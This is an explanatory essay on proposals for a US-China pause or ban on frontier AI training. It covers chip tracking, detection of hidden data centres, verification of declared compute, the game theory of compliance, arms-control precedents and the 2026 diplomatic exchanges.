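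In *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, suggest a pause of about ten years. They assume that the United States and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other has done so. Governments would register existing training chips, check how their owners used them and gradually retire them. Scientists could still use some of the chips at internationally governed sites, for research they declared in advance.

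The main advantage of the plan is that, as co-author David Krueger points out in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026), an inference-only chip could not help train a new model even if someone stole it. Under MIRI's rules, a secret project could still use a smuggled H100 for training.

A pause that let factories go on making ordinary chips would become easier to break every year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China pause AI development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Both keep adding compute during the pause, so a secret project started late would need less time to reach the level at which development paused than one started early. Inference-only chips, which can run AI models but not train them, would largely remove this problem.

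The older chips would still be a danger. Krueger says governments could locate more than 99.9% of them, but that could still leave up to 1,000 missing for every million in the world. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A thousand chips of the same kind would need at least 33 years to do that much work. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, a project that began four years into the pause could train a model as good as Astra on those thousand chips in about five months. The authors accept that the length of the pause depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. A ten-year pause would therefore probably need something like MIRI's restrictions on research, unless the shortage of training chips slowed progress by itself.

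### Slowing down without a ban

Many people whom the press describes as wanting a pause are asking for less. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause dangerous work. The Los Angeles Times reported this under the headline *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). More than 1,100 employees of AI companies later asked the US government to support the development of tools for slowing AI, but they did not ask it to use them yet (Shivam, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*).

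The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers the most concrete options in *How to pace the US frontier*. Under the simplest, companies would temporarily stop improving frontier models and use all their compute to serve customers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives figures for the others. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. Or it might have to wait nine months before using a new model for AI research, so that its newest system could not immediately help build the next.

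Another option is to cap each company's risk of causing a catastrophe at about 1% a month. A company that stayed at the cap for a year would still have an 11% chance of causing one (1 − 0.99^12). This cap would also be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because nobody knows how to measure the risk to within one percentage point.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in September 2026: independent reviewers inside AI companies, shared standards among democracies, and eventually a global agreement. The first two would not bind China, which matters because the AI Futures Project puts the leading country only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader stopped improving its models, the rival would need about a year to catch up.

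A country that slows down alone could make the world less safe. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a cap on monthly risk and a delay on using new AI models for research both make the leading country less likely to cause a catastrophe. But if the other country keeps racing, the same rules raise the chance that one of the two causes a catastrophe, presumably because the less careful country is more likely to reach advanced AI first.

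If the United States and China both took part, a ban could target the most dangerous work without limiting all large-scale training. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading laboratories to enforce a ban on AI that does AI research by itself. Companies could keep improving their products in other ways, but they would have to let a rival power's inspectors read their messages and code, which may be harder to agree to than having their chips counted.

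### What it would cost

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, proposed a six-month pause. Critics said that stopping would hold back innovation and help whoever carried on. Scher and colleagues concede much of this about their own draft, under which the world would give up some useful AI, industry and financial markets would lose money, and the United States would lose its technological lead. They think these losses are worth accepting because they believe the alternative could lead to human extinction. A reader who thinks extinction very unlikely will probably find the losses too great.

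Supporters of the hardwired pause are more reassuring about the economy. People and firms have not yet made full use of current models, and they could go on adopting them throughout the pause. That would protect today's services better than the value of AI companies, since investors have paid for models that do not exist yet. Supporters also warn that companies with approved models could become monopolies, with no newcomers to keep prices down.

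A ban would also hold back some scientific research. Scher and colleagues expect the research restrictions to affect only the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to advance frontier AI, and their proposal would exempt tools for particular sciences. But narrow AI is hard to distinguish from general AI. A method for training a better chemistry model may also work for a general one, and reviewers who were unsure would have a reason to refuse it. Some medical advances would be lost this way, including some that nobody had foreseen.

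The most serious objection comes from *AI pause will likely backfire*, which argues that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would make a permanent worldwide tyranny more likely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think the present course is worse, because superintelligence might put one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

How intrusive a ban becomes depends largely on whether it has to cover ordinary computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that it does not yet have to, because a dangerous project would need 5 to 10% of the world's consumer hardware, which no government could gather secretly. The paper considers limits on consumer chips if production approached twice its current level. Continued algorithmic progress could make such limits necessary sooner, so strictly banning the work of a small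 number of researchers may spare everyone else from surveillance.

### What armies could still do

A ban on training advanced AI would not in itself ban military AI. MIRI's summary of the fifteen articles includes no limits on drones, targeting software or autonomous weapons. MIRI suggests that, as a first step towards the agreement, the United States and China promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, but this promise would be separate from the agreement.

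A program that recognises tanks in drone footage usually takes far less than 10^22 FLOP to train, so an army could develop it without seeking approval. The chip that runs it inside a drone is also far too small to count as a cluster. The industrial automation that the draft explicitly permits would help a drone factory as much as a car factory.

Armed forces could also keep using existing general models to look for flaws in an enemy's software, analyse intelligence or draft weapon designs. If Scharre is right that the American and Chinese militaries both lag well behind the frontier, they could compete for years over technology that a ban did not cover. A hardwired pause might even help them, since it would encourage factories to make chips that run approved models cheaply. Those models would be approved on safety grounds and could still help design missiles.

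MIRI's rules on clusters would interfere with military work more than its limits on training would. An armed force with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would have to put them under international monitoring, and MIRI's summary mentions no military exemption. Generals would surely demand one, and if they got it, a military data centre would be the obvious place to hide a forbidden training run.

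A ban could stop the contest for decisive military advantage to the extent that it depends on ever better general models. A ban that held would make an intelligence explosion much less likely. Existing models might still find better algorithms if a state ran enough copies of them, so the restrictions on research would have to apply to AI systems as well as people. With models frozen, the balance of power would depend more on factories, training and the speed of adoption. China's strength in manufacturing would then matter more, and US leaders might see a ban as replacing a race they were winning with one they could lose.

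A pacing agreement would not stop the race, because both countries would still be competing for a decisive advantage, but it could make the race less dangerous. If both countries delayed the use of new models in AI research, the sudden leads that most threaten deterrence would be less likely, and each country would have more time to respond to what the other built.

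## Could inspectors detect a secret AI project?

Inspectors could probably find a secret project that kept 100,000 advanced chips in one place, but they would probably miss one with 1,000 chips unless somebody told them about it. Whether that is good enough depends on how few chips a dangerous project needs and how many chips governments can account for before anyone hides them.

To check that a state is keeping to an agreement on AI, inspectors have to find any chips and data centres it has not declared and establish what its declared chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a cheating state would choose whichever route was less likely to get it caught. If inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing misuse at a declared data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, the state would use a hidden one, and the chance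 of catching it would be about 30%. Closer monitoring of the declared site would not raise that chance.

### Following chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips rather than searching for data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which hold AI chips, and a developer could divide one training run among several sites. Chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones.

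Inspectors and cameras at those factories would log each chip under a unique number. Records would then track the chip through testing, packaging (which joins the processor to its memory) and shipping until it reached a registered data centre. A company that resold its chips would have to report the new owner. If customs records showed a shipment leaving one country and no registered site elsewhere received it, investigators would know how many chips were missing. Auditors could also check whether firms that sell cooling and networking equipment had customers missing from the list of declared data centres. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this registration to the US rules for medicines such as Xanax, which remain cheap.

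Inspectors would not need to count every chip. If 1% of the chips registered at a site are missing and inspectors look for 300 chosen at random, their chance of discovering at least one gap is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge in *How to Catch a GPU* that tracking could bring new chips under control, because few companies can make them and a secret factory for advanced chips would be too large and complex to build. If tracking failed, governments could close the factories. Krueger would start by halting chip production, which he told Canadian members of parliament would be more robust than a complicated system of technical checks, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

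Koopmanschap and Barten considered only technical feasibility. They did not examine how China would confirm that the US government was policing American companies, or how the US would confirm that the Chinese government was policing Chinese ones.

### Chips already in use

Tracking would start too late for chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which it could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's list of individual data centres, which covers only large ones, accounts for 15% of the chips.

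A million missing chips would be a serious gap. If Fithian is right that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on a little over 100,000 chips, a tenth of them would be roughly enough to repeat that training run.

Most of those chips probably belong to ordinary firms that would register them if the law required it. If no new chips reached hidden sites, inspectors would need to search only once, and the hidden stock would shrink as old chips failed. This argument is strong where a government wants its companies to comply, but weaker where the government itself plans to cheat, because it could hide some of its chips before the first count.

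### Looking for a hidden data centre

Suppose a hidden site holds 100,000 H100-equivalents, each drawing about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the cooling is included. The site needs

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 MW

This is about as much as 115,000 American homes use. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the site has to release. The table shows how these signs weaken at smaller sites, using Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of the cooling equipment. The last column gives the time each site would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit on training in MIRI's draft ban.

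| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | A large industrial site with extensive cooling | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 1 month |
| 100 | 140 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months |

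Satellites can photograph any country without permission, and cooling towers are the best thing to look for. About 43% of large US commercial buildings have one, but only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres do. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents could fit into 2,000 square metres, so towers beside a building that small would be unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in a set of satellite images but missed all the smaller ones, although there were only four.

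Power companies could look for customers whose demand hardly changes between day and night. Data centres fit that pattern, but so do smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. Inspectors would also need the suspected country's help to get the records, which belong to utilities there. A site with 100 H100-equivalents would be one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers. MIRI's draft would require registration of anything above 16 H100-equivalents, but 16 together use less power than 20 homes, so inspectors could not enforce that rule with satellites or electricity meters.

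These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than public research suggests.

A hidden site could break the draft's limit quickly, but it would take much longer to match the best current models. By Fithian's figures, a project with 10,000 chips of the kind that trained Astra would need at least three years to do as much computation as Astra's training used. Inspectors would have that long to find it, unless better algorithms shortened the training.

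### People who might talk

A large AI project employs many people who could reveal it. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors listed in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google's paper on Gemini. These lists probably leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centres. Scher and colleagues propose that investigators talk to cooling technicians and hardware vendors as well as AI researchers.

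An agreement could require companies to let employees see, in confidence, some of what the company had told inspectors. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, so someone who noticed a false declaration could report it without having to find a contact. Anonymity and financial rewards would encourage such reports. Inspectors could interview staff separately and look for contradictions. Intelligence agencies would continue to recruit informants and intercept messages, which they can do without the other country's consent.

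An informant can reveal a site that inspectors would not spot in satellite images. But a government could limit a secret project to a few people whom it vets and monitors, and AI is reducing the number of engineers such a project needs. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Anyone planning a violation could leave out that training, although the people who left it out might report the violation.

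### Adding up weak evidence

Several unreliable methods can work fairly well together. Suppose that in any year satellites and power records have a 20% chance of exposing a hidden site, supplier audits 30%, and informants 40%. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. If the three methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 66%

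The chance of detection rises to 96% over three years, but it is only 9% over one month, which is how long 1,000 H100-equivalents would take to exceed MIRI's limit. Building the site would take more than a month, which would give inspectors more time, but only if they knew what to look for.

The methods may not be independent. A government that is good at hiding things from satellites is probably good at controlling its suppliers and its staff too. Suppose there is an even chance that it hides the site so well that all three methods fail. To keep the average rates the same, the chances in the other cases have to double, to 40%, 60% and 80%. The chance that at least one method succeeds is then

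0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 48%

Waiting longer barely raises the chance of detection, because a site that escapes in the first year probably escapes in later years for the same reason. The chance never rises above 50%. Governments would need to test the methods against people really trying to defeat them before relying on a high combined figure.

Detection methods would also raise false alarms. The world has between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres that draw more than 0.1 MW, so a method that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 100 to 300 suspect sites. Inspectors would have to visit these sites, so an agreement would need to allow challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site that one party suspects. Governments could limit these visits to sites that two or more methods had flagged, but they would then miss some real violations.

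### What declared chips are doing

An inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is calculating. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to find out, which they call layers because each could back up the others. Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence could also help find undeclared chips.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Each chip signs a record of its own work | A state might break the protection on chips it holds |
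| Network taps | Devices copy some of the data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the measured activity with the declared work | The margin of error could hide a violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report false declarations | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
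| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

On-chip reporting would give the most detail. A chip's signed record could show which code and data had produced a model without revealing either to the inspectors. But each chip would be reporting on its own work inside a building held by the state under inspection, which could tamper with it. Researchers with small budgets have broken the security of several leading companies' chips. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once a chip is made, so fixing one could mean replacing the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

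Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can design them for security alone and attach them to existing chips. A network tap could sample the traffic at random. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* outlines a design in which the operator cannot predict which connection the inspectors will sample or when.

Inspectors could also re-run parts of the declared work. The operator of a data centre would record each job's code, data and some intermediate results. Inspectors would pick segments at random, repeat them on computers that both sides trusted, and compare the results. If 5% of the segments were false, 60 checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Even an honest operator's results may not match exactly, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. The test must therefore allow some differences,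 which a cheat could try to exploit.

Re-running the declared work shows that it took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. To check for other work, inspectors would estimate the chips' total computing from their power use and subtract the declared work. The remainder is never exactly zero. If the measurements were accurate to within 5%, the operator of a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents could hide the work of 5,000 of them, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in six days. Power measurements are better suited to an agreement with generous limits than to one as strict as MIRI's.

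Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method that needs no access to code. Technicians would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still run a finished model and send out text, but it could not easily join a large training run, because chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data. Inspectors would check the cables and install cameras to make sure nobody changed them. The slow connections might also prevent some permitted uses, such as generating video, and might not stop new training methods that need less communication.

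### What is ready now

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each method would take to put into practice, assuming strong political support.

| Method | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| A register of chips, and inspectors to count them | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre | Under 2 years |
| Security devices attached to existing chips | 2 to 3 years |
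| Chips that reveal their location through the timing of signals | 2 to 4 years |
| New AI chips with strong security built in | 3 to 5 years |

Two years later the technical methods are still mostly prototypes, and there has been little serious effort to develop them, so the estimates are best read as counting from the start of such an effort. Baker and colleagues found grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for work on devices that would monitor chips, and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a wider range of hardware. AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the chips and data centres to be monitored.

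The 2026 prototypes are small. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a system that combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team decides how to test the equipment, tries to defeat it and publishes the results, including failures. Such a test is more informative than a demonstration by the builders, but results from one research cluster are weak evidence of how the equipment would perform in a hostile government's data centres.

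*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' summary of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that proving which model a data centre is running looks feasible with current methods. Security features in today's chips are generally not suitable for the largest models. Zero-knowledge proofs use mathematics to show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its contents. They used to take many orders of magnitude longer than the calculation itself, but researchers have been narrowing the gap. Proving how much computation went into training still needs research.

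In an interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which wrote a report on AI risk for the US government, imagines a disaster that persuades an American president to demand a halt. He says the technology to confirm with confidence that China had stopped does not yet exist. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a review by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let operators switch them back on. An agreement could therefore begin before the tools were ready, but it would cost governments far more, and they would be under pressure to make exceptions.

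### How far nuclear inspections are a guide

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and several of its methods would work for AI. Countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check samples of it. The agency's cameras show whether anyone has tampered with them. Its inspectors examine the design of a nuclear plant and visit during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes, and they could do the same at a data centre. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own work, so an AI inspectorate would need a way to receive and follow up such tips.

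A secret AI project would be harder to find than a secret nuclear program in other ways. Nuclear material is radioactive, while an AI chip looks like any other computer part from a distance. Weapons-grade uranium has few innocent uses, but a forbidden training run uses the same chips and electricity as a permitted one, and a small run looks like ordinary commercial computing. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure changes little from year to year, whereas the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling.

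Software is also easy to copy. The weights of the largest models take up several terabytes, which fit on a few ordinary drives, so a state could copy a finished model and move it before inspectors arrived. Inspectors who find stolen plutonium can take it back, but seizing a model would not remove copies kept elsewhere. The state would still need many chips to run the model on a large scale, and inspectors could look for those. But to prevent the state from getting the model at all, they would have to find the project before training finished, and ideally while the state was still assembling the chips.

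### Closed sites and secrets

The IAEA's example helps least with military sites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States or China to open their nuclear weapons programmes to the agency. Either country could put a training cluster on a military base and refuse entry, saying that the building held intelligence systems or war plans. Both countries would have buildings like that, so the excuse would often be true.

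If a country refused an inspection, inspectors could treat the refusal as evidence of a violation, as Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors already can. Chip records would also show how many chips the armed forces had received, even if nobody could see them in use. To protect military secrets, inspectors could rely on power meters outside a building, which reveal less than a visit, or let the host cover unrelated equipment while they were inside. These measures might be enough if military sites held few AI chips. If those sites held a large share of a country's chips, exempting them would leave inspectors with little worth checking.

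Inspections could also expose secrets at civilian sites. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* places data centres between missile silos, which are large and easy to recognise, and biological laboratories, where the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. A cluster of thousands of chips is easy to spot, but it may serve a chatbot company, an intelligence agency and an army at once. To check a training run, a rival would want to know how many chips the site has, how they connect and how busy they are. The answers would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis and where the bottlenecks were.

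Baker and colleagues propose a partial solution, which is to run the tests on joint computer clusters. The inspecting side would supply and operate the machines, and the inspected side would control what left the cluster, letting out little more than a yes or no. AI systems could do the auditing, because their memory can be erased afterwards. Some facts are also less sensitive than they seem. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and the location of a data centre is probably no more dangerous to reveal.

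War on the Rocks warns that even brief answers, given in a long series, could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records. A government would also have to consider what future AI might infer from data it handed over today. No one yet knows whether inspectors could fully separate evidence of compliance from other secrets against an opponent with the resources of a state, and a state that believed it had a large lead in AI would risk the most by letting them try.

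## Would the United States and China sign such a ban and keep it?

Inspections can help only if the United States and China sign an agreement that allows them. Each government would then have to conclude, year after year, that complying served it better than cheating. The decisions to sign and to comply both depend on what a government expects to gain by racing while its rival holds back.

### When restraint pays

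Suppose each government can either restrain its AI programme or race. The table gives invented payoffs for one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above 50%. Both governments hold back and get 4 if they expect restraint from each other, but both race and get 1 if they expect a race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt.

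If racing alone is worth 6 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner could dictate terms to the loser, then racing is better whatever the rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma: both governments race and get 1, although each would get 4 if both held back. Promising to hold back does not solve the problem, because each side would gain by breaking its own promise.

Inspections can solve it if they catch a cheat early enough for the rival to start racing too, so that cheating pays only 1. If the chance of that is *d*, a government that cheats on a compliant rival can expect

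6(1 − *d*) + *d* = 6 − 5*d*

This is less than 4 when *d* is above 40%. Inspections must be better if racing alone is worth more. The threshold rises to 67% if racing alone is worth 10, and to 84% if it is worth 20. A 48% chance of exposing a hidden site in time would therefore be just enough in the first case and far too little in the other two.

These thresholds assume that the rival is certain to comply. When compliance is uncertain, better inspections reduce how much a government must trust its rival. If the prize is 6 and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a cheat in time, a government should keep the agreement only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to keep it too. If inspectors have an 80% chance, the government needs to think its rival only 9% likely to comply.

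### Would winning be worth it?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. It starts from two beliefs of those who support racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The leading state might also lose control of a system that was, by assumption, stronger than any army. Staying ahead of every competitor would require very fast progress, which would leave little time to learn how to control the system. And if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's elected government.

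Their illustrative payoffs for a government are 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too, so even poor inspections might be good enough.

Katzke and Futerman also explain why a government might race even though it knows the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision.

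Whether racing alone beats mutual restraint depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Count mutual restraint as zero, winning as a gain of *W* and a catastrophe as a loss of *D*. If the chance of catastrophe is *q*, racing alone is worth

(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*

which is negative when *q* is above *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*). A government that thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good should not race alone if the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. If it thinks the two are equal in size, the threshold is 50%.

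Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement close to superintelligence would be extremely unstable. A few months' lead might become permanent, and it would be too easy for a state to break the agreement and reach the forbidden capability before others could respond (breakout). In terms of the example, he thinks a state would gain a great deal by racing alone and inspectors would rarely catch a cheat in time. Cheating on a nuclear treaty is less dangerous to the other side, because a state that discovers it still has its own weapons, while a state that gave up its AI programme might have no means of responding.

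The assumption that governments understand the danger looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2024. In September, Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. A president who thinks *q* is close to zero will see a prisoner's dilemma, even if Katzke and Futerman are right about the real risk. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states mainly want to survive. A government that wants to dominate the world will value winning more and accept a higher risk.

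### Why arms control is rare

Rivals seldom negotiate limits on arms, even though an arms race wastes money that both could spend on something else. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) attributes this to the inspections that an agreement requires. A state has to let its rival see enough to confirm compliance, but the same information may show the rival what to attack. If inspections that would reassure the rival would also expose the state to attack, the two sides cannot agree, even if both want the race to stop.

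In the example above, moving from a race to mutual restraint raises each side's payoff from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. Suppose inspections need a 40% chance of catching a cheat to deter cheating, and inspections that good would reveal secrets worth 3.5 to the inspected state. Neither government would sign, because each would lose more from the inspections than it gained from restraint.

Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War. These three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had reason to fear inspections. American intelligence used the UN inspections of the 1990s to eavesdrop on the forces that protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States bombed those forces in December 1998.

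In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later asked why the problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Almost all technology has both military and civilian uses, but they think two differences matter. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. If the two look alike, inspectors need more access. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is widely used, inspectors will come across many secrets unrelated to the treaty. Agreement is hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is widely used.

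Most AI is like that, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all of it would probably fail. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, because building it would require the largest data centres and no economy depends on it yet. They recommend keeping the chips that train such systems away from the chips that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the training chips without seeing the military ones. Separating them would be fairly cheap, and a government could begin before any treaty existed.

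But the companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell today's models to businesses and armed forces. An inspector who could read their code and training plans would learn a lot about those models too. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that a superintelligence project would be harder to recognise if developers could divide training among many sites or do it with much less compute.

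### Four treaties

The record of arms control supports both theories in part.

| Treaty | What it limited | How the parties checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers of five powers | No inspections, but large warships take years to build and are hard to hide | It lapsed at the end of 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons beyond five states | International inspections of civilian nuclear material | Four other states have nuclear weapons |
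| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors at bases and factories | The two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, but the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |

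The INF Treaty fits Vaynman and Volpe's account well. The missiles had no civilian use, and because the treaty banned the whole class, finding a single one proved a violation. But the missiles were just as recognisable when earlier Soviet leaders refused inspections on their territory. A change of leadership led the Soviet Union to accept them. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* traces the treaty partly to the 1985 summit, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war could not be won.

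Biological weapons are the opposite case, since the same equipment can also make vaccines. But as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out, negotiations to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention also failed because of ordinary disputes about commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. Negotiators would face all three again over AI.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably been the most successful of the four. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and more than 60 years later there are nine. But its inspections apply mainly to states without nuclear weapons, while the United States and China keep theirs. An AI ban would require the two strongest states to accept inspections themselves, so the treaty is better evidence of how they might treat other states than of whether they would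 accept such a ban.

The Washington Naval Treaty is the closest precedent for a bargain between a leader and a rival that is catching up. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Many Japanese officers resented being held to third place, and Japan eventually demanded equality. Meanwhile the navies competed in cruisers, submarines and aircraft, which the treaty limited loosely or not at all. A ban on training large AI models could similarly push competition into drones and factories.

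*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) gives a more political explanation, that treaties succeed when they can satisfy three groups: people who want to get rid of weapons, people who want to make war less likely, and people who want an advantage over an enemy. The essay's example is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. An AI ban would appeal to people who fear extinction or war, but at present neither government expects to gain an advantage from one. Many American officials think a ban would give up the American lead, and many Chinese officials think it would make that lead permanent.

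### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. When Xi visited Washington for three days in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in the Americans' use of the term "super intelligence" for the technology. Neither text defines an incident.

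A phone line between the two governments could still be useful if one country's AI agents broke into the other's infrastructure. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how either government would convince the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack. A phone line might prevent a war, but it would not slow either country's AI research.

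Less than a day after Xi left, Trump ruled out slowing down. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was at least a year ahead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," which is an objection to inspections as well as to a ban.

A government that expects to win the race is a harder obstacle to a ban than the prisoner's dilemma. It may value a race at 5 and mutual restraint at only 4, in which case even perfect inspections would not persuade it to sign. Its view would have to change first, either because its lead shrank or because it came to see winning as more dangerous. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that even without an agreement, the United States could slow down by itself and keep its lead.

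China has its own objections. When the heads of several American AI companies called for a slowdown in September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that fear-mongering and confrontation would disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed *Global Times* accused Anthropic's chief executive of trying to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on December 2 that "development is paramount". Gao wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy instead of holding it back. China might therefore accept common safety tests long before it accepted a limit on training.

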